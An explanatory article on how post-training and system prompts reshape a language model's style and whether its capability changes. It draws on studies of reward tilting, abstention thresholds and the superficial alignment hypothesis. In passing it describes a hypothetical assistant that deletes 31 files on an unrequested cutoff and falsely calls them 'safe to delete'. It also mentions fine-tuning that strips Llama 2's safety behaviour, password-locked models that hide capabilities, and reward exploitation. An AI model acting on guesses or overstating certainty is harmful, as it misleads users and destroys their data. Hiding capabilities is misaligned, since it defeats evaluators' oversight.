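# How fine-tuning and system prompts change a model's conversational style, and whether its capability stays the same

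## What conversational style is, and what it means to leave capability unchanged

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Two assistants can draw on the same information and still answer differently. One might reply in a single terse sentence, and the other in five friendly paragraphs with headings and a question at the end. *Conversational style* is the way a model usually responds, including its tone, length and format, and how readily it hedges, asks questions, agrees or acts.

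Developers choose a model's style deliberately and often treat it as separate from ability. OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT users that picking a different personality does not change what the product can do. Whether that is true depends on what "can" means and how developers gave the model its style.

### Where a style comes from

In *pre-training*, the first stage of building a model, the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. Each batch of examples slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that its predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has no consistent conversational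 style. It may continue a question with three more questions, because some web pages list questions one after another.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining. Much of it is *fine-tuning*, meaning further training that changes the weights of an existing model. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects example responses and trains the model to imitate them. In *preference training*, people or another model compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. The developer can train a separate *reward model* to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and penalises drift from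 a frozen copy of the starting model.

Post-training affects what a model can do as well as how it talks. It includes reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer who intends only to adjust the tone may therefore change the model's ability too.

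Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so researchers often use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction BA to a chosen weight matrix W, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Researchers can later remove the adapter or merge it into W. The adapter's small size limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, but not necessarily how much the model's behaviour changes.

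A *system prompt* is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the model's responses depend on it just as they depend on the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, has sample prompts of about a dozen lines that make the same model formal, terse or enthusiastic.

Prompting takes less work than fine-tuning, but it does not always work. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), researchers tried to get models to reply in a natural, conversational tone, which they scored with a standard readability formula. Asking for the tone in the prompt did not reliably produce it, but fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples, with suitable settings, raised the share of conversational replies above 90%.

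### What a model can do and what it does by default

From here on, *capability* means the best a model can do on a task when it is well prompted and trying. *Default performance* is how well it does in the style it is deployed with. *Style* is how it sounds and behaves while doing the task. People often confuse the three, partly because they can directly observe only a model's responses, and each response reflects all three.

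The gap between capability and default performance resembles an older distinction in linguistics, where a speaker's competence (knowledge of the language) can exceed their performance on a given occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) applies this distinction to models. A model's competence would lie in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in what it outputs when prompted.

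*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a different formulation that is more practical for testing. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the capability. For example, it can tell a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. *Elicitation* is the search for such a prompt, or for a small amount of training that has the same effect.

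An episode from April 2026 shows default performance dropping while capability stays the same. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The line capped text between tool calls (when the model runs a command or edits a file) at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression. Then, while investigating user complaints that also had two unrelated causes, engineers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it, and that the problem did not affect its API, which outside developers use to access the models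 directly.

The drop was small, at 3% on one evaluation that Anthropic does not name, and the company says the line caused it in combination with other prompt changes. Because the weights did not change, the models could still program as well as before, but they performed slightly worse under the terser prompt.

Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a lower score afterwards is harder to interpret. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what it had learned. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on half of the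 old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the brief training. It got nearly all of them right. When they did the same with the model from the end of the training on new people, it still got 96% right.

Something similar happened in a real chat model, where what changed was close to a persona. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent lowered its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

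Some of the loss is real, however. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also used invented biographies and found that recall of the old facts could collapse, partly recover as training on new facts continued, and then decline slowly and permanently. The collapse occurred because the model's internal representations of all the old facts shifted together, which hid the facts. The slow decline came from accumulating changes to individual facts. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. Both biography experiments trained models on new facts, so they provide little evidence about how much a change of tone would erase, but they show that fine-tuning can both hide and destroy knowledge.

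### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their files to "clear out the old reports". In each case below, the assistant has looked only at file names and dates.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | "Done. I deleted the 31 reports dated before 2025." |
| Asks first | "Should I delete them or move them to the archive? And how old is old?" |
| Answers fluently | "Good idea, that folder is crowded. The 31 reports from before 2025 are out of date and safe to delete. Say the word and I'll remove them." |
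| Flags what it does not know | "I found 31 reports from before 2025. I don't know whether anyone still needs them, and I haven't checked for a backup. Nothing is deleted yet." |

Some of the differences are only in wording. "Good idea, that folder is crowded" could be added to the start of any of the four replies without changing anything else, and "Done" could become "All finished!" with a broom emoji.

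Deleting the files and choosing 2025 as the cutoff are both decisions. The user never mentioned 2025, and only the reply that asks first lets them choose the cutoff. "Safe to delete" is a factual claim, though it can pass for a confident tone. The assistant has no grounds for it, and a user who believes it will agree to the deletion. The reply that flags the assistant's ignorance uses the same count and cutoff but leaves the user with a different belief about the risk. A rough test is whether swapping one phrase for another would change which files exist tomorrow or what the user believes about them. If it would change neither, the difference is only wording.

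All four replies draw on the same abilities: listing files, reading dates, deleting files and writing a sentence. Their results differ even though capability is equal, and which style performs best depends on facts outside the conversation. The assistant that acted at once saved the user a turn if they meant exactly those 31 files, but it did the most damage of the four if the accountants needed one of the reports from 2023.

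Instructions for developers also blur this line. OpenAI's guide advises keeping a personality focused on how the agent responds, "not what it must do". Yet its sample "Efficient" prompt tells the agent to do as directed on technical tasks, and its "Fact-Based" prompt tells it to state its assumptions or ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. In the task with the old reports, these two prompts would plausibly leave the folder in different states.

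### How a test in one format can miss the change

Most benchmarks pose complete questions with one right answer, unlike the request about the reports, so a model's handling of incomplete requests can change a great deal without lowering its score. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO with low-rank adapters to give four small open models from 2024 either a "thinking" manner, built on logic and consistency, or a "feeling" one, built on empathy and personal values. On tests of school arithmetic, easy science and reading comprehension, 22 of 24 scores moved by less than 1.2 percentage points. But when the models had to recommend films, the feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B asked a further question in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the thinking version.

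Accuracy also changed on tasks outside the three standard tests. The feeling version of the same model labelled 72.4% of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions as unclear, compared with 2.7% for the thinking version and 23.9% for the original. In all four models, the thinking version scored better on this task than the original.

Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.65 points lower on the science test when prompted to adopt the feeling manner, but only 0.15 points lower when the manner was trained into its weights. Prompting did not change the weights, so the larger drop is purely in default performance. These are small models, and newer ones may well react less.

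*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that assigning a role also makes newer models worse at following explicit constraints. The researchers ran tasks from real user logs with and without a role, such as cardiologist, on eight models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the role, a *model judge* (a language model that scores responses) found more expert depth in seven of the eight, so grading only for depth would have shown an improvement. But compliance with constraints such as a word count or a ban on commas fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight.

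How a task is spread across a conversation matters in much the same way. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either as one full instruction or in pieces, one per turn, with another model playing the user. Performance averaged 39% lower when the task came in pieces. Aptitude, which is performance in the best simulated conversations, fell a little, while unreliability, the gap between the best and the worst conversations, grew a lot. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it, as the assistant that deletes 31 files on a guess does. This habit doesn't lower scores on a benchmark that states the whole task up front.

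### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim that style leaves capability unchanged is that a model does the same work equally well in any style. The weak form is that style changes what the model says but not what it could say.

A single drop in a controlled comparison is enough to refute the strong claim that changing a model's style never changes its capability. The brevity instruction in Claude Code's system prompt caused one such drop, though a small one. This result doesn't show how large such drops can get or which styles cause them.

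The weak form is harder to refute. It is true of system prompts almost by definition, since deleting the prompt restores the original model. Users of a product usually cannot delete the prompt, however, so they get the default performance even if the model could do better without it. The weak form could realistically fail only under fine-tuning. Testing it there would mean giving the original and restyled models the same good prompts or the same light training, then comparing their best scores. A drop in the default score alone does not refute the weak form. If a model trained to be warm makes more factual mistakes, someone still has to check whether a better prompt restores the right answers.

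That check can mislead in either direction. If no prompt works, the right one may be hard to find, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues consider it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. If light training works, it may have taught the model a new skill rather than revealed a latent one; *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats distinguishing the two as a problem that needs its own mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' safeguard, retraining on half of the old questions and testing on the other half, works well for separate facts. The equivalent for a general skill such as programming is less clear, because practice on one half of the problems also teaches something about the other.

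## Theory: how changing the weights on objectives changes the style

Developers usually train a chat model on more than one goal. For example, they may want it to get things done and also to check before it does something irreversible. They give each goal a number, its *objective weight*, which sets how much that goal counts. Papers also use "weights" for the numbers inside the network, which are unrelated. For an idealised model, we can work out in a few lines of algebra how changing the objective weights changes the style.

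### The reward-tilting formula

Suppose the developer has one reward model for each of two goals. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to combine their scores in a weighted sum, with nonnegative objective weights that add up to one. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with a high total score.

Training purely for reward would ruin the model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model trained this way does best by giving the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures exactly what people want. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages, over the new model's responses, the logarithm of the ratio of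 each response's new probability to its old one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score, which makes the reward model's errors harder to exploit.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best trade-off in a few steps. Fix a prompt, treat the probability of each possible response as a free number, and require these numbers to add up to one. Then look for the point where no small change in them improves reward minus penalty. At that point, the logarithm of each new probability equals the logarithm of the old one, plus the reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every response. Undoing the logarithm gives the standard result:

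new probability = old probability × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) / Z

Here r₁ and r₂ are a response's scores on the two goals, and w₁ and w₂ are the objective weights. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, so a higher weighted total multiplies the old probability by a larger factor. The smaller β is, the more the rewards shift the new model away from the old one. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

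Given the request to clear out the old reports, the starting model might act at once half the time and ask first half the time. Acting scores 1 on getting things done and 0 on caution, and asking scores the reverse. With β = 0.5 and objective weights of 0.8 for getting things done and 0.2 for caution, acting gets 0.5 × exp(0.8/0.5), or 2.48, and asking gets 0.5 × exp(0.2/0.5), or 0.75. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.77 for acting and 0.23 for asking. If the developer swaps the weights, the model acts only about 23% of the time. The result also depends on β. With the original weights, the model acts 57% of the time at β = 2 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1.

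*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this ideal model can still give every response the starting model could. Two responses with the same total reward keep the same relative odds. So if the rewards depend only on style, correct answers are as common among the model's terse replies as they were before training.

Overall accuracy can still change. Suppose a model's long answers are right 80% of the time, because they work through the steps, and its short answers 60% of the time. If it gives each kind half the time, it is right 70% of the time. Training that raises the share of short answers to 77% lowers the model's default accuracy to about 65%, although neither kind of answer has got worse. A user who asks for a long answer still gets one that is right 80% of the time.

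### When to answer and when to ask

In practice it also matters whether a reply is correct, which is uncertain when the model writes it. The best choice then depends on the model's confidence and on how the developer scores mistakes.

Consider a model that can either answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the scoring in the prompt: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

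p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose the model is 60% confident. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and answering gains 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain, even though its belief about the answer is the same.

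The threshold t can be read as the weight on avoiding errors. Suppose being right has weight w₁ and avoiding errors has weight w₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1. Answering is worthwhile when p × w₁ > (1 − p) × w₂, which simplifies to p > w₂. A developer who puts 75% of the weight on avoiding errors is in effect asking for a model that answers only when it is more than 75% sure.

Most benchmarks, by contrast, set t to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that always guesses beats one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Training a model to abstain therefore lowers its score even if its knowledge doesn't change.

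A model trained with the KL penalty would switch gradually between answering and not answering around the threshold. If the starting model answers half of the questions on which it is 60% confident, then under the tilting formula with β = 0.5, the trained model answers 60% of them when t = 0.5 and 23% when t = 0.75. Some real models behave roughly as if they had a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts the threshold for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, at about 39% confidence when the prompt doesn't specify one.

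The choice between acting and asking works in much the same way. Say the right action is worth 1, a wrong action costs L, and asking costs c but always reveals the right action. Acting earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking earns 1 − c. Acting is better when p − (1 − p)L > 1 − c, and solving for p gives

p > 1 − c/(1 + L)

With p = 0.8 and L = 1, acting earns 0.6. If c = 0.6, the threshold is 0.7 and asking earns 0.4, so the model acts. If c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.9 and asking earns 0.8, so it asks. The model is equally sure of what the user wants in both cases, and only the penalty for interrupting them differs. A larger penalty for mistakes also favours asking. If L = 9, perhaps because the files have no backup, the threshold is 0.94 even when c = 0.6, so the model asks.

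Researchers have built agents on this reasoning. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user, with no threshold to tune by hand. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, by up to 1.36 utility points where questions required a lot of effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same comparison by sampling several candidate questions and actions and estimating the value of the best ones.

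The simple formula can overstate a question's value because it assumes that the user's answer resolves all uncertainty. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no value as information if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its possible next actions. A model trained to end every reply with a question would ask many questions of this kind.

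### Choosing the objective weights after training

If a developer trains a separate model for each setting of the objective weights, every new setting needs another training run. Several methods avoid this retraining.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the copies' network weights in the proportions a user preferred. Averaging works, which is surprising because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. It depends on the copies staying close to their shared starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. With LLaMA 7B, the averaged models came close to models retrained for each mix of rewards, as measured by how far the whole range of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on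 summaries of Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for the retrained models (lower is better).

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging network weights is not guaranteed to give the best model for a mix of objectives. They combined the models' predictions instead. For each candidate token (a word or piece of a word that could come next), they raised the probability from each model to the power of the weight on that model's objective, then multiplied the results.

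The tilting formula explains why this works. Leaving out Z, each model's probability for a response is the old probability times exp(r/β) for its own reward. Because the objective weights add up to one, the product is the old probability times exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), the formula for the mixed reward. In the example with the reports, a model trained only to get things done would act 88% of the time, and one trained only for caution would act 12% of the time. Combining them this way with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 77% again, whereas a weighted average of the two probabilities would give 73%.

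The match is exact for whole responses and approximate when the program chooses one token at a time. With three objectives weighted equally, Shi and colleagues' method obtained 12.8% more reward than averaging network weights did, but it has to run all the models at every step.

Other methods train a single model to follow a setting in the prompt. In SteerLM, as *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, one model scores the attributes of each response in a dataset, and another learns to produce the responses given those scores. A user can then request, for example, a low verbosity score. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method did not explicitly enforce the requested scores, and adds a training step that brings responses closer to those scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026) applies this kind of conditioning during pre-training, using signals extracted from the text itself.

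Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the objective weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward the model according to the same mix. During training, they gradually focus on the mixes that the model currently handles worst. In one test, the user asks which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With the weight split evenly, it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. The same network produces all three replies, so the model still has the information in the first reply when it refuses.

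They also tested the trained model on a pair of objectives it had not trained on, changing only the weights stated in the prompt. Its replies covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's replies to the same prompts. Writing objective weights into a prompt therefore does little unless the model has learned to use them.

Lee and colleagues also compared how much compute several methods needed on one task, using eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. One of the methods was Rewards-in-Context, which is similar to SteerLM and puts target reward scores in the prompt.

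| Method | Models trained | How the user sets the mix | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run per mix | 11 | Picks one of the trained models | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | Averages network weights | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | Puts target scores in the prompt | 20.12 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 1 | Puts objective weights in the prompt | 8.95 |

Rewards-in-Context's results collapsed when the replies were scored with different reward models, which suggests that it had fitted the original reward models rather than the goals behind them. *MATO* (2026) takes personalisation further by letting each user state goals in words, such as "use concise language", and set a weight for each when the model runs.

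Most of these experiments used Llama models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, and measured success by reward models' scores. They show that developers can adjust a mix of goals with little computation, but provide little evidence about how each mix affects capabilities such as mathematics.

### A system prompt as evidence about the speaker

An ordinary system prompt can change the style even though it contains no objective weights. One explanation starts from the pre-training text. Many kinds of people wrote it, so working out who is writing helps a model predict how a passage continues. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) credits Andreas (2022) with the idea that a prompt conditions the model on a particular kind of agent, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) with the related view that a chat model role-plays the character its prompt specifies.

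*R²A* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. In simplified form, the probability of a response is a sum over possible personas:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(response | persona, prompt)

A system prompt that begins "You are a blunt senior engineer" makes the model more likely to reply as a blunt engineer would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's *persona selection model* (2026) extends this idea to fine-tuning. In their account, pre-training gives the model many personas, and post-training and the conversation together determine which one it presents. Consistent with this, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for persona traits, taken from a model's activations early in pre-training, could still steer the fully post-trained model.

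The text of a system prompt and the scores from a reward model can both be treated as evidence, and the arithmetic is similar. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits new evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read the tilting formula this way, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the result a generalised Bayes update.

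If this account is right, a prompt that mentions only tone can also change accuracy. People who write bluntly, warmly or hesitantly differ in what they know and how careful they are, so a model that imitates one of these styles may also match the typical accuracy of people who write that way.

*R²A* presents its formula as a description of behaviour and does not claim that the network has separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out. Almost any behaviour fits some mixture of personas, so the theory rules out little without evidence from inside the model.

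### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula sets the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network cannot do this, because the same weights produce its replies to every prompt. Training that makes a model quicker to delete files may also make it quicker to send emails, even if no reward encouraged that. OpenAI ran into this problem when a habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the personality whose training had rewarded it. Korbak and colleagues add that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the ideal probabilities.

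*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates these failures of fitting from errors in the objective itself. More data can bring the trained model closer to the formula's optimum if the network is large enough and the training method works well, but it does not help if that optimum differs from the range of responses the developer wanted. For example, a warmth reward that scores agreement highly would have this problem however well the training went.

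The guarantee that every response keeps some probability also has little practical force. With objective weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and β = 0.02, the ideal model in the example with the reports asks first in about one in ten trillion requests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network cannot reach the optimum, training tends to collapse onto a few high-reward outputs, even though the KL penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's variety. A developer who optimizes strongly for one objective can therefore make some responses almost impossible to get from the same prompt. A different prompt or a little more training might bring them back, but the formula does not guarantee it.

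### When reweighting raises performance

Reweighting can also make a model look much more capable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and training gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.2, the formula predicts a success rate of 60% after training. The model could already have given any of these answers before training, but someone who asks it only once will see a large improvement.

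Something like this happens in reinforcement learning on mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled answers from the original model, 23.5% were correct, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern on several mathematical benchmarks. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

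Part of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from what looks like a mannerism. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 10.0% of them per attempt, compared with 19.3% for a version trained by reinforcement learning, which consistently began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word, then letting it continue unaided, raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain. The opening word affects the result because everything the model writes next depends on it.

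Most of the gain came from later choices. Zhang and colleagues also let the original model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Neither inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules nor making the original model's likely responses even more likely reproduced this benefit. The benefit depended on which words the trained model chose at particular points, so copying its verbal habits throughout would not be enough.

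*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that such training also encourages correct reasoning, rather than only reweighting existing solutions. With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps, so counting final answers may exaggerate what the base model could do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest gain in reasoning after longer training, in addition to a much larger effect from formatting.

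Whether this counts as a change in capability depends partly on how many attempts we allow. A programmer can run tests on 64 candidate programs and keep one that passes. But someone with 64 conflicting answers to a medical question usually has no such test, so a correct answer that appears only once is of little use.

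## Evidence from weights and activations: how much post-training adds to a model

If reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model's existing answers more likely, post-training as a whole might work similarly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this idea in *LIMA* as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and post-training teaches it which of the many formats it has read to use with people.

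If the hypothesis about where abilities come from is true, a developer can give a model a new style without rebuilding its abilities, but careless training could still hide or erase them.

### The original evidence

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if post-training mainly teaches a format, a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also did better than one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

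These comparisons measured which responses people liked. They do not show that 1,000 examples are enough for mathematics or programming.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B Chat write responses to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or parts of refusals. The base and tuned models disagreed less as the response went on.

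Lin and colleagues then gave base models a system prompt and three example answers written in an assistant's style, without changing the models' weights. With this method, called URIAL, the strongest base models were rated as high as or higher than their fine-tuned versions on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model could see the chat model's earlier words at every step, so the test shows that it can continue a good answer but not that it would have started one. Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, but in the AIME experiment described earlier, changing about 4% of tokens nearly doubled a model's score.

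### Measuring adaptation by program length

The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. The *complexity* of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. Write C(T, δ) for the complexity of task T at score δ, and C(T, δ | θ) for its complexity when the program can also use a model with weights θ, which do not count towards its length. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

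I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

For example, a program written from scratch to solve 90% of school arithmetic problems must be able to read English, plan the steps and calculate, but one that can use a good language model might need little more than a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program if it can use a pre-trained model.

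No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three main kinds. One puts instructions or examples in the prompt, another fine-tunes the model on examples stored in the program, and the third adds a stored low-rank adapter. They measured a program's length by counting the script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries. They used the model to compress the stored text, so text that the model finds predictable adds little to the length. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

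One study tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), English-to-French translation and instruction following. Without adaptation, none of the pre-trained models scored above 29.6% on the mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it the script that ran the model, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. By comparison, the pre-training text for Olmo 3 7B was about 24 terabytes. This is good evidence that most of what the larger model needed for school mathematics was already in its weights.

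However, post-training made that ability much easier to reach. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to get its best mathematics score and one of about 3.1 megabytes to get its best instruction-following score. With the post-trained version, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped, so the length needed fell by a factor of roughly 500 for mathematics and 2,500 for instruction following.

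A prompt can easily hold 1.25 kilobytes, whereas the programs that took hundreds of kilobytes worked by changing the weights. Post-training can therefore let users get an ability by asking for it when they previously would have needed fine-tuning. This is a new capability if we count only what prompts can elicit, but arguably not if we also count what light training can elicit.

SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. The best mathematics score any program got from its pre-trained version was 58.4%, using a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. The post-trained version scored 82.8%. Part of this gap may come from the training data, which included material based on the GSM8K and instruction-following benchmarks. SmolLM3 also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the end of its first pre-training stage and the start of post-training. The program lengths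 are only upper limits, so a shorter or better program may exist.

These experiments adapted models to tasks rather than changing their tone. Still, 545 bytes, about the length of a short system prompt, more than doubled a model's score. A prompt meant only to set the tone can be just as long, so being short doesn't guarantee that it will leave default performance unchanged.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

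In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object that LIMA tested mostly conversation. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores rose roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, which would be about 1.15 if b were 5.

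GPT-4o also classified the errors. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. A developer who checked only the formatting might have stopped at 100 examples, well before the model stopped improving at the task.

In another experiment, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They measured accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better response.

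| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Combining several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model with the chatty assistant style, although that model was right less than a third as often as the other. This result weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which relied on the same kind of preference judgement, mostly by people.

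The rising scores are harder to interpret. More examples might teach a model to reason, or they might make it apply more reliably what it can already do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that the hypothesis should always specify a target score, because reaching 70% may take very little information and gaining the last few points a great deal. Their own results fit this pattern, since even much longer programs hardly improved Olmo 3 32B beyond 78.4% on mathematics. So Raghavendra and colleagues' criticism refutes the claim that a little adaptation gets all of the available performance, but not the claim that it gets most of it, at least for this model and task.

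### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Since 2025, researchers have had a similar argument about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve sometimes, or also teaches it to reason better.

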